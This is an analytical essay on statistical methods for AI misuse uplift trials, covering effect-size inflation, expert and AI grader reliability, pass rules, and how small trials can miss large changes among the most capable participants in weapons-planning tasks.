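### Reading a large ratio

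A large ratio from a very small trial can be decent evidence that AI helped, but it is much weaker evidence of how much. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 was significant and the ratio of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. If the scores were about equally spread in both comparisons, a ratio had to be above 1.7 to be significant. So if Opus had truly raised scores by half, a ratio of 1.5, the trial could have reached significance only by overstating the gain.

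Ratios are also unreliable when the score without AI is close to zero, because a small change in that score changes the ratio greatly. In the Beam trial, five more points for one person in the lower-scoring arm would have reduced the ratio from more than 16 to about 7. Reporting the two averages and the interval for their difference avoids this problem.

Some large ratios are more believable. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI did about four times as well as those without it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. This was the largest gain on any of their tests, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. But there is independent reason to expect a large effect, because the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a novice could gain a great deal just by copying the answers. When the true effect is large compared with the standard error, a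 significant estimate exaggerates it only slightly. No such argument supports a large ratio in laboratory work, where a good answer from a model does not complete the task.

Exaggerated estimates can also make the next trial too small. OpenAI said it would use the data from its first study to decide how many people later ones needed. Researchers can sensibly take the spread of scores from an earlier study, but they risk recruiting too few people if they also take its effect size. Suppose a first trial with 25 people per arm reports a significant gain of 0.64 SD when the true gain is 0.3 SD. Researchers who plan for 0.64 will recruit 31 people per arm and believe they have 80% power. Their real power will be 32%, and if they find no significant gain, the second trial will look like a failure to confirm the first.

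Gelman and Carlin recommend planning a trial around a realistic effect taken from outside evidence. They warn against planning for the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller still. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for that smallest effect. Their advice seems better for a misuse trial, because missing an effect too small to worry anyone does little harm. But judging how much a significant estimate is likely to be inflated still requires a realistic guess at the true effect.

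## How much noise expert graders add

The smallest effect a trial can detect depends on how much scores vary, and some of that variation comes from the graders. Nobody can test a plan for an attack by carrying it out, so experts have to read it and judge how well it would work. Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's study, accept that all research on such weapons has this limitation. Their experts' estimates were projections that will never be checked against real outcomes.

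Random grading errors make a real effect harder to detect. Errors that favour one arm are worse, because they can produce a false effect or hide a real one.

### Where the errors come from

Experts often disagree about the same piece of work, particularly when they have to rate it on a scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. They all gave different answers on 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions and 19.8% of the rating questions. In those cases, most of the ratings were close together, such as 1, 2 and 3.

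Some graders are also consistently harsher than others. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, two clinicians graded severity with the same written rubric. One departed from the rubric's grade three times, always downwards, and the other four times, always upwards. They graded different material, so this only suggests that one was harsher. If one person grades every plan in a trial, that person's harshness lowers both arms' scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. If different people grade different plans, some plans get a harsher grader by chance, which adds random error to the scores.

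Coarse scales add little noise. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which is only 2% of the variance if scores have an SD of 2 points. Converting scores to passes and failures does more harm. With OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10, a disagreement over whether an answer deserved a 7 or an 8 could decide whether someone passed.

AI also changes how people write up their work. The long answers in OpenAI's AI arm may have earned points for details that people in the other arm had found but not written down. Gupta and colleagues told their experts not to mark down brief bullet points if they were fairly sure the participant could have added detail with more time. This instruction reduces the advantage of long answers, but it requires graders to guess what the participant knew.

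The hardest judgement is probably whether a whole plan would succeed, because graders have so few real cases to learn from. Gupta and colleagues asked two panels, one of technical experts and one of terrorism and security specialists, to judge this for the same AI-assisted biological plans. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the security specialists put it at 19.6%. The team had set a threshold of 4%, based on past plots, and the plans fell below it because the team used the lower figure. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have been well above it. A verdict based on a fixed threshold can therefore depend on who did the grading. The disagreement need not bias a comparison between arms, since both panels rated plans from both arms.

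### What random error costs

Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they do not change the expected gap between the arms. They do spread the scores out, which makes the same gap smaller in standard deviations. Reliability, written *r*, is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the SD) that reflects real differences in the work. The variance of the scores is therefore 1/*r* times the variance of the plans' real quality, which gives

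**observed effect in SDs = true effect in SDs × √r**

The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/*r*.

Averaging several graders helps because their independent errors partly cancel. With *k* graders, the variance of the error falls to 1/*k* of what it was, and

**reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

In the invented trial with 25 people per arm, plan scores had an SD of 20 points. Suppose one grader scored each plan with a reliability of 0.5, so half the variance was grader error. The table shows the effect of adding graders, for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

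| Graders per plan | Reliability | Observed effect as a share of the true effect | Minimum detectable gain with 25 people per arm | People per arm needed to detect a gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% | 14.1 points | about 77 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 82% | 12.2 points | about 58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 89% | 11.1 points | about 48 |
| No grader error | 1.00 | 100% | 9.9 points | about 39 |

Adding a second grader reduces the required sample by 19 people per arm, while adding a third and fourth together reduces it by only 10 more. The trial needs at least 39 people per arm however many graders it uses, because participants themselves differ in how well they plan.

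The minimum detectable effects given earlier for real trials already include grader error, since they are measured in SDs of the observed scores. But they make the trials look more sensitive to real improvements than they were. With 25 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 0.70 SD in the scores. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.5, that corresponds to an improvement of about 1 SD in the actual quality of the plans.

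### Errors that graders share

The formula for averaging assumes that graders make independent errors. If every grader gives long, fluent plans a few extra points, the average score for those plans will also be a few points too high, however many graders there are.

More graders can make a false alarm more likely. Suppose that AI does not improve plans, but every grader gives AI-assisted plans 4 extra points for polish. With 25 people per arm and one grader per plan, the invented trial would show a significant benefit 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With four graders, this would rise to 23%, because there is less random error to hide the bias. Experts might instead mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot, which would hide a real benefit.

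Agreement statistics do not show whether graders share a bias, and a shared preference for long answers may make them agree more. Blinding helps only if graders cannot recognise AI-assisted writing. Amazon's facilitators removed explicit references to the model, but doing so leaves a chatbot's style in place.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes modelling each score using several factors at once, such as who graded the answer, who or what wrote it and how long it is. Such a model can show whether graders differ randomly or because some are consistently stricter or favour certain answers. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data.

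In an uplift trial, adjusting scores for length may remove part of the real benefit, since a plan can be longer because the model supplied a missing step. And if all the graders favour AI-assisted plans equally, their scores look the same as they would if those plans were better. Researchers would need outside evidence to tell the difference. For example, they could rewrite some internet-only plans in a chatbot's style without adding content and see whether the scores rise.

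### Amazon's study

Amazon's study is the largest of the trials that rely on expert judgement. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part. In each field, one group spent six hours writing a plan with only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise it with the model for four hours. Another group wrote a plan with only the internet, and a third wrote one with the model. The team could therefore measure how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch ("generative uplift") and how much it helps them improve an existing one ("revisionist uplift").

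Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Two technical experts and two security specialists scored each plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, the team brought in another expert. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings, which the team averaged.

Most of the scores rest on fewer opinions than that number suggests. Only the technical experts rated accuracy and completeness, so those scores are averages of two or three ratings. The only scores that both panels gave were for the overall chances that a plan would deliver a weapon and cause mass casualties. If one expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the average of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for four.

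Neither the paper nor its appendices give an agreement statistic or the share of plans that needed another expert, so nobody outside the team can say how reliable the scores were. Readers could have roughly estimated the noise from that share alone. If a third of the pairs of scores had differed by 3 points or more, for example, each expert's random error would have had an SD of about 2 points on the 11-point scale.

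*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who rely on human graders to state whether agreement between graders was high, and requires an agreement statistic for full credit. It covers benchmarks and does not claim to be sufficient for uplift trials, but its reasons for reporting agreement also apply to those trials. OpenAI did not publish an agreement statistic for its GPT-4 study either.

### What two passes cost

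Amazon finds material uplift only if the same measure improves by at least 10% of the scale's range in both the generative and revisionist comparisons, and both gains are significant after a Bonferroni correction. The team argues that this separates a real improvement in plans from noise.

Requiring two passes also makes real effects easier to miss. If the two comparisons are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing, both pass only 64% of the time. At 50% each, both pass 25% of the time. The real comparisons are not quite independent, because both use the first-day plans of the people who later revised them as a baseline. If those plans happen to be weak, both gains look larger. This makes a double pass somewhat more likely, but never more likely than a pass on the harder of the two comparisons. For an 80% chance of passing both, independent comparisons would each need about 89%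 power, which takes 36% more participants than 80% power for one-sided tests at the 5% level.

The correction for many measures is probably stricter than it needs to be, because a model must also pass two comparisons on the same measure. A model does have many chances to pass, since experts gave five kinds of rating to each of the five stages of a chemical or biological plan, plus four overall estimates, for a total of 29 measures. The paper does not state how many tests it corrected for. If it was 29, each comparison had to reach a p-value below 0.0017. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, requiring both p-values to fall below about 0.04 would have limited the false alarm rate on each measure to the same 0.0017. The stricter threshold is useful mainly when the model really helps in one comparison and could pass the other by chance.

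Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Their rule treats this as no material uplift. Whether it should count as a false alarm is debatable, because a real attacker could use the model only for the kind of work where it helped.

The only material uplift the team found was radiological, and the team described it as slightly above the threshold. The text emphasises gains on technical measures when people wrote plans from scratch. For chemical plans, the model improved some security-related measures during revision but no technical ones. Amazon later added safeguards by changing the model's training and content filters, which brought it back below the thresholds in a repeat test.

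The strict rule makes the radiological finding harder to dismiss as chance than a single significant result would be, but it also makes the negative findings in the other three fields weaker evidence of no effect. However, everyone who revised a plan had the model, so the revisionist comparison cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of four more hours of work.

The experts also rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better for 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological ones. The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A high rating for a model's advice is therefore a poor substitute for comparing people who had the advice with people who did not.

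### When an early mistake voids the rest

Graders also need a rule for plans that contain one serious mistake. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, a participant who missed a basic step received no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that section, because those steps would not have worked. Walsh (2024) objects that a person who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right scores about the same as a person who knows nothing.

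OpenAI's rule is realistic for someone who follows a plan once and cannot correct it. An attacker who kept trying might find and fix the mistake, and would then benefit from the later steps that OpenAI's score left out.

The rule also reduces power. In an invented example, a task has ten steps worth one point each, and AI raises everyone's chance of getting any one step right from 70% to 80%. If every correct step counts, the average score rises from 7 to 8, and a trial needs about 23 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If points stop at the first mistake, the average rises from 2.3 to 3.6, but luck spreads the scores so widely that the trial needs about 63 people per arm. OpenAI voided only the later steps in the same section, so the loss of power in its study was probably smaller.

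The same rule makes a score depend heavily on a few of the grader's decisions. One biorisk expert scored OpenAI's responses, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. The formula for averaging graders does not apply because confirming a score does not produce an independent one.

Amazon's experts had the opposite instruction. They scored each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, and considered the plan as a whole only in the overall estimates. Scoring stages separately shows more clearly where a model helps, but a plan with one fatal flaw can still score well on most measures.

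### Measurements that need no judge

Some trials avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that nobody has to judge, such as the cell counts and DNA sequences in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. In five of the eight sets of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, people select answers from a list. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends checking an agent's output with software over having people or models grade it.

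Removing the grader doesn't necessarily increase power. The wet-lab trial's measure of success was much more objective than Amazon's measure of plan quality, but the trial had only nine completions of the core tasks to analyse. A score from 0 to 100, even with some error, can record partial progress that a pass-or-fail result misses. Checkable tasks also tend to be narrower. A machine can detect whether cells are alive, but not whether a plan for obtaining equipment would have attracted attention.

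### How well experts agree

Published estimates of grader reliability in neighbouring fields vary too much to safely assume a value for misuse trials. Most use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which typically runs from 0 to 1.

*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), a randomised trial in which people interpreted poems with or without AI, reports an ICC of 0.76 for the quality of their interpretations and writing. The two graders had trained on pilot data in two-hour sessions until they agreed on how to apply the rubric. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 74 add-on skills for medical research agents without agreed calibration examples, and their ICC was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49). Grader error raises the number of participants needed by about a third at an ICC of 0.76 and more than triples it at 0.30. With an ICC of 0.30, a trial would need ten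 graders per plan to raise reliability to 0.8.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports an even worse result. Two experts rated the overall quality of AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, and their scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the observed improvement of 0.39 points. A gap that size doesn't by itself prevent the study from detecting the improvement, because errors partly cancel over many ratings. But the ICC was −0.15, so the ratings gave almost no consistent information about which analyses were better. Negative ICCs can occur in small samples when the rated work barely differs in quality.

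Low reliability is a particular risk in trials with novices, because reliability depends on how much the work varies as well as on the graders. If a grader's reliability is 0.5 with a mixed group, it falls to 0.33 with a group of novices whose work has half as much real variance. A pilot with both experts and beginners would therefore make the grading look more reliable than it will be in a trial where nearly all the plans are weak.

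### AI as a grader

An AI grader, or autograder, can score thousands of answers cheaply, so researchers have begun to test whether it can replace experts. In preliminary work at RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues found that an autograder matched human experts when scoring laboratory protocols (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025). They say a more rigorous study is needed before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

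A later RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), used 48 biology questions from that project to compare AI graders' scores with the average scores of three biologists with PhDs. The simplest method, giving the model the experts' rubric in a single prompt, generally worked best. With that method, GPT-4.1 was off by 12% of the scale on average, compared with 19% for three research assistants with little training in biology. The difference was not statistically significant in the team's most cautious analysis.

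This is good evidence that an AI grader can do at least as well as a non-expert, but not that it can replace an expert. A language model much weaker than GPT-4.1 wrote all 48 answers, so the study provides little evidence about grading work by people, some of whom had AI help. An average error of 12% is also slightly larger than the 10% gain that Amazon's rule requires. Averaging over many plans would partly cancel random errors of that size, but not errors that are consistently in the same direction.

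Graders can err consistently in one direction. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), most of the models that graded a bioinformatics course were significantly more generous than the human teaching assistants on difficult questions but showed little bias on easy ones. Averaging several such models would keep most of that generosity. Checking an autograder against a single expert leaves a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company validated its autograder for biological questions against one trusted expert and adjusted the rubric after that person's feedback, which could also build the expert's own strictness into the scores.

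In uplift trials, the most worrying grading errors are those that differ between arms. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that autograders tend to prefer longer answers and machine-written text, especially text from their own model. The AI arm's plans are likely to be longer and to contain more of both kinds of text. An autograder could therefore match experts closely on average and still exaggerate the benefit of AI, so researchers need to compare its scores with experts' scores separately in each arm.

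## How a small average effect can go with a large change among the most capable

Perfect grading would make a trial's average more precise, but the average can stay almost the same while the number of people at the very top changes a lot. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare behaviour rather than average effects.

### Three scenarios for the tail

If people's ability at a dangerous task follows a bell curve, and only those at least 4 standard deviations (SD) above the average can complete it, then about 32 people in a million can do so without AI. This small group at the far end of the curve is called the tail.

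In a *uniform gain* scenario, AI adds 0.2 SD to everyone's ability. People who started at least 3.8 SD above the average can now succeed. There are 72 of them in a million, 2.3 times as many as could succeed before. To detect the shift in the average with 80% power, a trial needs about 310 people per arm for a one-sided test at the 5% level, or about 390 for a two-sided one. With 25 per arm, the one-sided test would miss the shift about five times in six.

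The number more than doubles because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the middle. If the bar is *t* SD above the average and everyone gains a small amount *d*, the number of people over the bar grows by a factor of roughly e^(*t* × *d*). The same gain of 0.2 SD therefore has a larger proportional effect on harder tasks. It multiplies successes by 1.6 when the bar is at 2 SD, by 1.9 at 3 SD and by 2.8 at 5 SD.

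In the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 people working without AI completed the core tasks, which implies that the tasks required ability about 1.5 SD above the average participant's. The team's central estimate for those tasks, a risk ratio of 1.32, corresponds to a gain of about 0.15 SD. On a task that required ability 4 SD above average, the same gain would multiply successes by 1.8. The upper end of the team's interval, a ratio of 2.35, would become a ratio of about 7. If AI raises everyone's ability equally, a risk ratio from a moderately hard task understates the ratio for a very hard one.

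In a *wider spread* scenario, AI doesn't change the average but moves everyone 10% further from it. This might happen if strong participants catch the model's mistakes while weak ones act on them. Someone 3.64 SD above the average now reaches 4 SD, and successes rise 4.4-fold, to 138 in a million. Comparing averages can't detect this, however many people take part. Comparing the spread of scores would detect it, but would take about 680 people per arm even if the scores followed a bell curve exactly.

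In a *rare large gain* scenario, one person in 100 gains 3 SD and nobody else gains anything. The average rises by 0.03 SD, and a trial would need about 14,000 people per arm to detect that. An arm of 25 people has a 22% chance of including anyone who gains. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. Splitting 110 people evenly gives arms of 55, and an arm of that size would have a 42% chance of including one.

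If 1% of people gain 3 SD, the average gain is 0.03 SD whoever they are, but the effect on the number of successes depends on who gains. If they are a random sample, successes rise about 51-fold, because someone who gains 3 SD only has to start 1 SD above the average to reach the bar for success. If they all come from the less able half, none of them reaches the bar and successes don't change. If they are the most able 1%, all of them succeed, which is 316 times as many people as before.

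Rare large gains may come partly from skill with AI. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If only a few volunteers have that skill, a trial's average mostly reflects the others' results.

| Scenario | Change in the average | Successes per million people | Increase over no AI | People per arm needed to detect the change in the average |
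|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32 | – | – |
| Uniform gain of 0.2 SD | 0.2 SD | 72 | 2.3-fold | about 310 |
| Spread 10% wider | none | 138 | 4.4-fold | no number is enough |
| Random 1 in 100 gains 3 SD | 0.03 SD | about 1,620 | 51-fold | about 14,000 |

A scoring scale may also be too short to record a change this far above the average. In the invented trial with an average of 50 points and an SD of 20, a plan 4 SD above the average would need a score of 130, but the scale stops at 100, only 2.5 SD above the average. Even a count of high scorers, like the one OpenAI made, therefore covers people well below the tail.

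### What zero successes rule out

In trials of very hard tasks, often nobody succeeds. The AI arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people. Suppose nobody in an arm of that size succeeded. If each person's true chance of success is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^77, which falls to 5% when *p* is 3.8%. The result would therefore rule out a true success rate above about 4%, by the usual 95% standard.

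Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. For 77 people, that gives 3.9%.

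A limit of 4% is more than 1,200 times the success rate for a task that 32 people in a million can do. An arm of 77 people would have a 99.8% chance of no successes without AI, a 99.4% chance if AI raised everyone by 0.2 SD, and an 88% chance if AI raised the success rate 51-fold. Seeing no successes is therefore almost no evidence against any of these scenarios. To bring the limit down to 32 in a million, a trial would need about 95,000 people, all of whom failed.

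Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk includes 20 million science and engineering graduates, and the 4% upper limit would amount to 800,000 of them. That number is a pessimistic limit rather than a forecast, because the rule of three gives the highest rate that the data reasonably allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several such probabilities are combined. Multiplying the upper limits for the laboratory work, the materials and the release of a virus therefore gives a figure far more cautious than a 95% limit.

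A Bayesian estimate with a supposedly neutral starting assumption doesn't solve the problem, because the data contain very little information about rates this low and the answer comes mostly from the assumption. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. After no successes among 77 people, one common choice (a uniform prior) gives an average estimate of 1.3%, and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives 0.6%. Among 20 million graduates, those rates correspond to about 250,000 and 130,000 capable people.

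The article recommends taking into account whatever else is known. One rough example is Righetti's central estimate that 1% of these graduates could build a known virus in a laboratory. If that estimate is right, an arm of 77 graduates has a 46% chance of no successes, so seeing none would lower the estimate only a little. The 4% limit applies only to people like the volunteers, working for as long as the trial lasted.

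### Why nobody can observe one person's gain

Rare large gains are harder to find because researchers can't directly measure each participant's gain. In most trials each person works in only one condition, so nobody can know what they would have scored in the other. A crossover trial comes closer, but each person either does a different task in the second condition or has already learned something from the first.

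*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that even a very large experiment shows only how scores are distributed with the treatment and how they are distributed without it. Adding participants therefore does not show which score in one arm goes with which score in the other.

In a hypothetical trial so large that chance plays no part, a quarter of the people in the internet arm score 30, a quarter 50, a quarter 70 and a quarter 90. In the AI arm, the quarters score 40, 60, 80 and 100. The two explanations in the table fit these results equally well.

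| Score without AI | With AI, if the ranking stays the same | Gain | With AI, if the ranking changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | +10 | 100 | +70 |
| 50 | 60 | +10 | 40 | −10 |
| 70 | 80 | +10 | 60 | −10 |
| 90 | 100 | +10 | 80 | −10 |

Everyone may have gained 10 points, or the weakest quarter may have gained 70 points and become the best while everyone else got worse. The average gain is 10 points in either case, and each arm's scores would look the same.

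The data do limit how many people AI could have helped. If 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, the share who succeed only because of AI must be between 20% and 40%. It is 20% if AI causes nobody to fail, and 40% if AI causes everyone who would have succeeded alone to fail. Statisticians have worked out similar limits for scores, and *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) describes several extensions of that work.

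*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding a lower limit on how many participants a treatment affects by more than a chosen amount. The paper applies it to a study of benzene and chromosome damage that compared 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who were not, treating exposure as if it were random. With 90% confidence, benzene's effect was harmful for at least 15 of the 40 people, and at least 5 points on the study's scale for at least nine of them.

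In a misuse trial, this method could show that some participants gained a great deal, but it can never show that nobody did, because its confidence intervals have no upper limit. About half the participants never use the AI, and the data don't limit how much any one of them would have gained from it. Small trials may not even provide a useful lower limit. In the invented trial with 25 people per arm and an 8-point gap between averages, a one-sided 95% lower limit on the largest gain, calculated from that gap, is just below zero.

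### Comparing the top of one arm with the top of the other

Researchers can still compare the best scores in the two arms. A quantile treatment effect is the difference between the two arms' scores at the same percentile, such as the 90th (the score that 90% of people fall below). Comparing the arms at several percentiles can reveal effects that don't show up in the average.

In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) used a randomised trial of a welfare reform in Connecticut to measure its effects across the earnings distribution. The reform let people keep their full benefits until their earnings reached the poverty line, whereas the old system reduced benefits as earnings rose. This gave people without jobs a reason to start work, but it gave some people who earned too much to qualify a reason to work less. The results were consistent with these incentives. Before the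 reform's time limits took effect, earnings did not change at the bottom of the distribution, rose in the middle and fell at the top. An average would have combined the gains with the losses.

These effects describe positions in a distribution. They describe individuals only under the assumption of rank invariance, which *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) defines as each person having the same rank with and without the treatment. In the four-group example, the quantile effect is 10 points at every position. This is correct for individuals if the ranking stays the same, but badly wrong if the weakest people become the best. According to the same paper, the average squared quantile difference is never larger than the average squared individual effect. In the example, if the ranking changes, the first average is 100 and the second is 1,300.

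AI could easily change the ranking, because writing good prompts and checking a chatbot's answers are different skills from searching the internet. A trial's results generally cannot show whether the ranking changed.

A government deciding whether everyone or no one should have access to a model needs to know how many people could do something dangerous in each case, but not whether they are the same people. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* makes this argument for any all-or-nothing policy, and *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) confirms that assumptions about ranking add no information about such totals. The ranking does matter to a developer that wants to know which users to screen.

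A bigger obstacle is that small trials measure gains among the most capable imprecisely. If scores follow a bell curve and AI adds 0.2 SD to everyone, a trial needs about 310 people per arm to detect the gain in the average, about 900 to detect it at the 90th percentile and about 4,300 at the 99th. In an arm of 25, the 90th percentile depends on the best two or three people. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* gives an example from a job-training programme. The average gain in annual earnings was about $1,800, with a standard error of $670. The estimated gain at the 90th percentile was about $2,800, but its standard error was almost $2,000.

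### Comparing stronger and weaker participants

Researchers can also sort people before the trial, by training or by a test, and compare AI's average effect in the stronger and weaker groups. This comparison doesn't require observing anyone's individual gain. The difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is much harder to estimate than the average effect.

A trial estimates the difference between two groups' effects less precisely than the average effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With *n* people per arm, the average effect has a standard error of SD × √(2/*n*). If half the people in each arm are strong and half are weak, each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is SD × √(4/*n*). The difference between the two effects combines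 both errors, so its standard error is SD × √(8/*n*), twice that of the average effect.

Gelman also assumes that the difference will be about half as large as the average effect. If AI added 0.25 SD for stronger participants and 0.15 SD for weaker ones, for example, the average effect would be 0.20 SD and the difference would be 0.10 SD. With half the effect and twice the standard error, the trial needs 4², or 16, times as many people for the same power. Detecting the average effect in this example would take about 310 people per arm, and detecting the difference would take about 5,000.

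The factor of 16 depends on that assumption about size. If the effects are 30 and 10 points, the difference equals the average and the factor falls to 4, the figure that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives. If they are 40 and 0 points, the trial needs no extra people. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for an average effect of 0.3 SD. The total sample rises from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 SD.

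Gelman's figure of 16 times as many participants may be too low for the most capable people, because his calculation splits participants into equal halves. If the capable group makes up only a tenth of each arm, the standard error of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is 3.3 times that of the average effect. Detecting a difference half as large as the average effect then takes 44 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

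A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 10% power, in a two-sided test, to detect a difference in effect half that size between two equal groups. Gelman calculates that estimates of this difference that reach significance would be more than three times too large on average. He concludes that researchers should expect to remain very uncertain about differences between groups, not that they should ignore them.

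*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a study of AI agents that help people reproduce the results of research papers. With five participants and 20 papers, the team found a statistically significant average benefit, but the sample was too small to examine properly where the benefit was concentrated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers choose groups in advance and state openly when a trial lacks the power to compare them.

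Choosing the right groups is also difficult. Bitler and colleagues found that averages for the usual subgroups of welfare recipients would not have revealed their main results, because the reform's effects varied far more within groups than between them. A misuse trial that groups people by academic degree could miss a few who gain a lot for some other reason.

### How much depends on the shape of the tail

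The results in the tail scenarios depend heavily on assuming a bell curve. The next table repeats the calculations with two other symmetrical curves that have the same average and SD but fatter tails. The bar stays at 4 SD.

| Shape of ability | Successes per million without AI | Uniform gain of 0.2 SD | Spread 10% wider | Random 1 in 100 gains 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 32 | 2.3-fold | 4.4-fold | 51-fold |
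| Logistic curve | 706 | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| *t* distribution, 5 degrees of freedom | about 1,790 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

With a fatter tail, many more people can already succeed without AI, so the same help multiplies their number by less. The 51-fold increase, the largest, shrinks to threefold or less. But a fatter tail raises the number of people added if everyone gains equally or the spread widens. A uniform gain of 0.2 SD adds about 41 people per million under the bell curve, 308 under the logistic curve and 440 under the *t* distribution. A rare large gain adds somewhat fewer people with a fatter tail, about 1,250 per million under the *t* distribution compared with 1,590 under the bell curve. The total number of capable people is still higher with a fatter tail in every scenario, so anyone worried about that total should be more concerned by fatter tails,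 even though the multiples are smaller.

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that attackers' resources and ability follow a power law, which has an even fatter tail. Under a power law, if AI multiplies everyone's ability by the same factor, the number of people above an ability threshold grows by the same proportion however high the threshold is. The relative change in the tail would then be no larger than the change at the lower thresholds that a trial can observe.

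Trials of the usual size are too small to show which curve is right. The best of 77 people will typically score about 2.4 SD above the average. The bell curve predicts that 0.6 people in such a group will score higher than that, and the logistic curve predicts 1.0. Any prediction beyond that point, including at the 4 SD bar, is extrapolation. The tail calculations therefore show that a small average effect can go with a large change among the most capable, but they provide no evidence that it does.

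### Whether the best have anything to gain

Unlike in the scenarios where everyone gains equally or the strongest gain most, the most capable people may gain nothing from a model because they already know the information it provides. This possibility is one reason Gupta and colleagues left skilled people out of Amazon's study. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, where AI helped the most experienced less and sometimes lowered the quality of their work.

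If AI helps weaker people more, the average can rise even as the number of successes falls. Suppose AI raises the average by 0.2 SD but narrows the spread by 10%. Under the bell curve, successes fall from 32 to 12 per million. This requires AI to make the very best people slightly worse. If it leaves everyone near the top unchanged, successes stay at 32 per million, however much the average rises.

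In the uniform gain scenario, the additional 41 successes per million come from people between 3.8 and 4 SD above the average, who fall just short of the bar without AI. Whether AI helps them depends on what they lack. A model might supply a missing fact or help them work out why an experiment failed, but it would do less for someone who lacks materials or manual skill.

This weakens a second reason that Gupta and colleagues give for leaving out skilled people. They argue that companies' safety frameworks are mostly about whether a model *newly* enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and that experts are not among those people. This is reasonable if AI gives a very large gain to some people who are far from being able to pose such a threat. If the gains are small, AI newly enables only the near-experts who could almost pose one without it, and Amazon's limit on participants'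 training excluded them by design.

A single bar also leaves out how much more harm a capable group could do with better tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when such a group combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. The review recommends that evaluators report uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise.

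## Who gains most from AI help: evidence across skill levels

The importance of the tail argument depends on who gains most from AI help. A trial with ordinary volunteers will tend to overstate the benefit to the most capable people if AI mainly helps weaker people catch up, and understate it if the strongest people gain most. Several trials have compared people with different skills, or compared people with the models they were using. Most of these trials are very small, and their results conflict, partly because they used different kinds of task.

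Skill can mean knowing the subject or knowing how to get good work out of a model. A biologist who has hardly ever used a chatbot and a programmer who uses one all day but knows no biology might both gain a lot, for opposite reasons.

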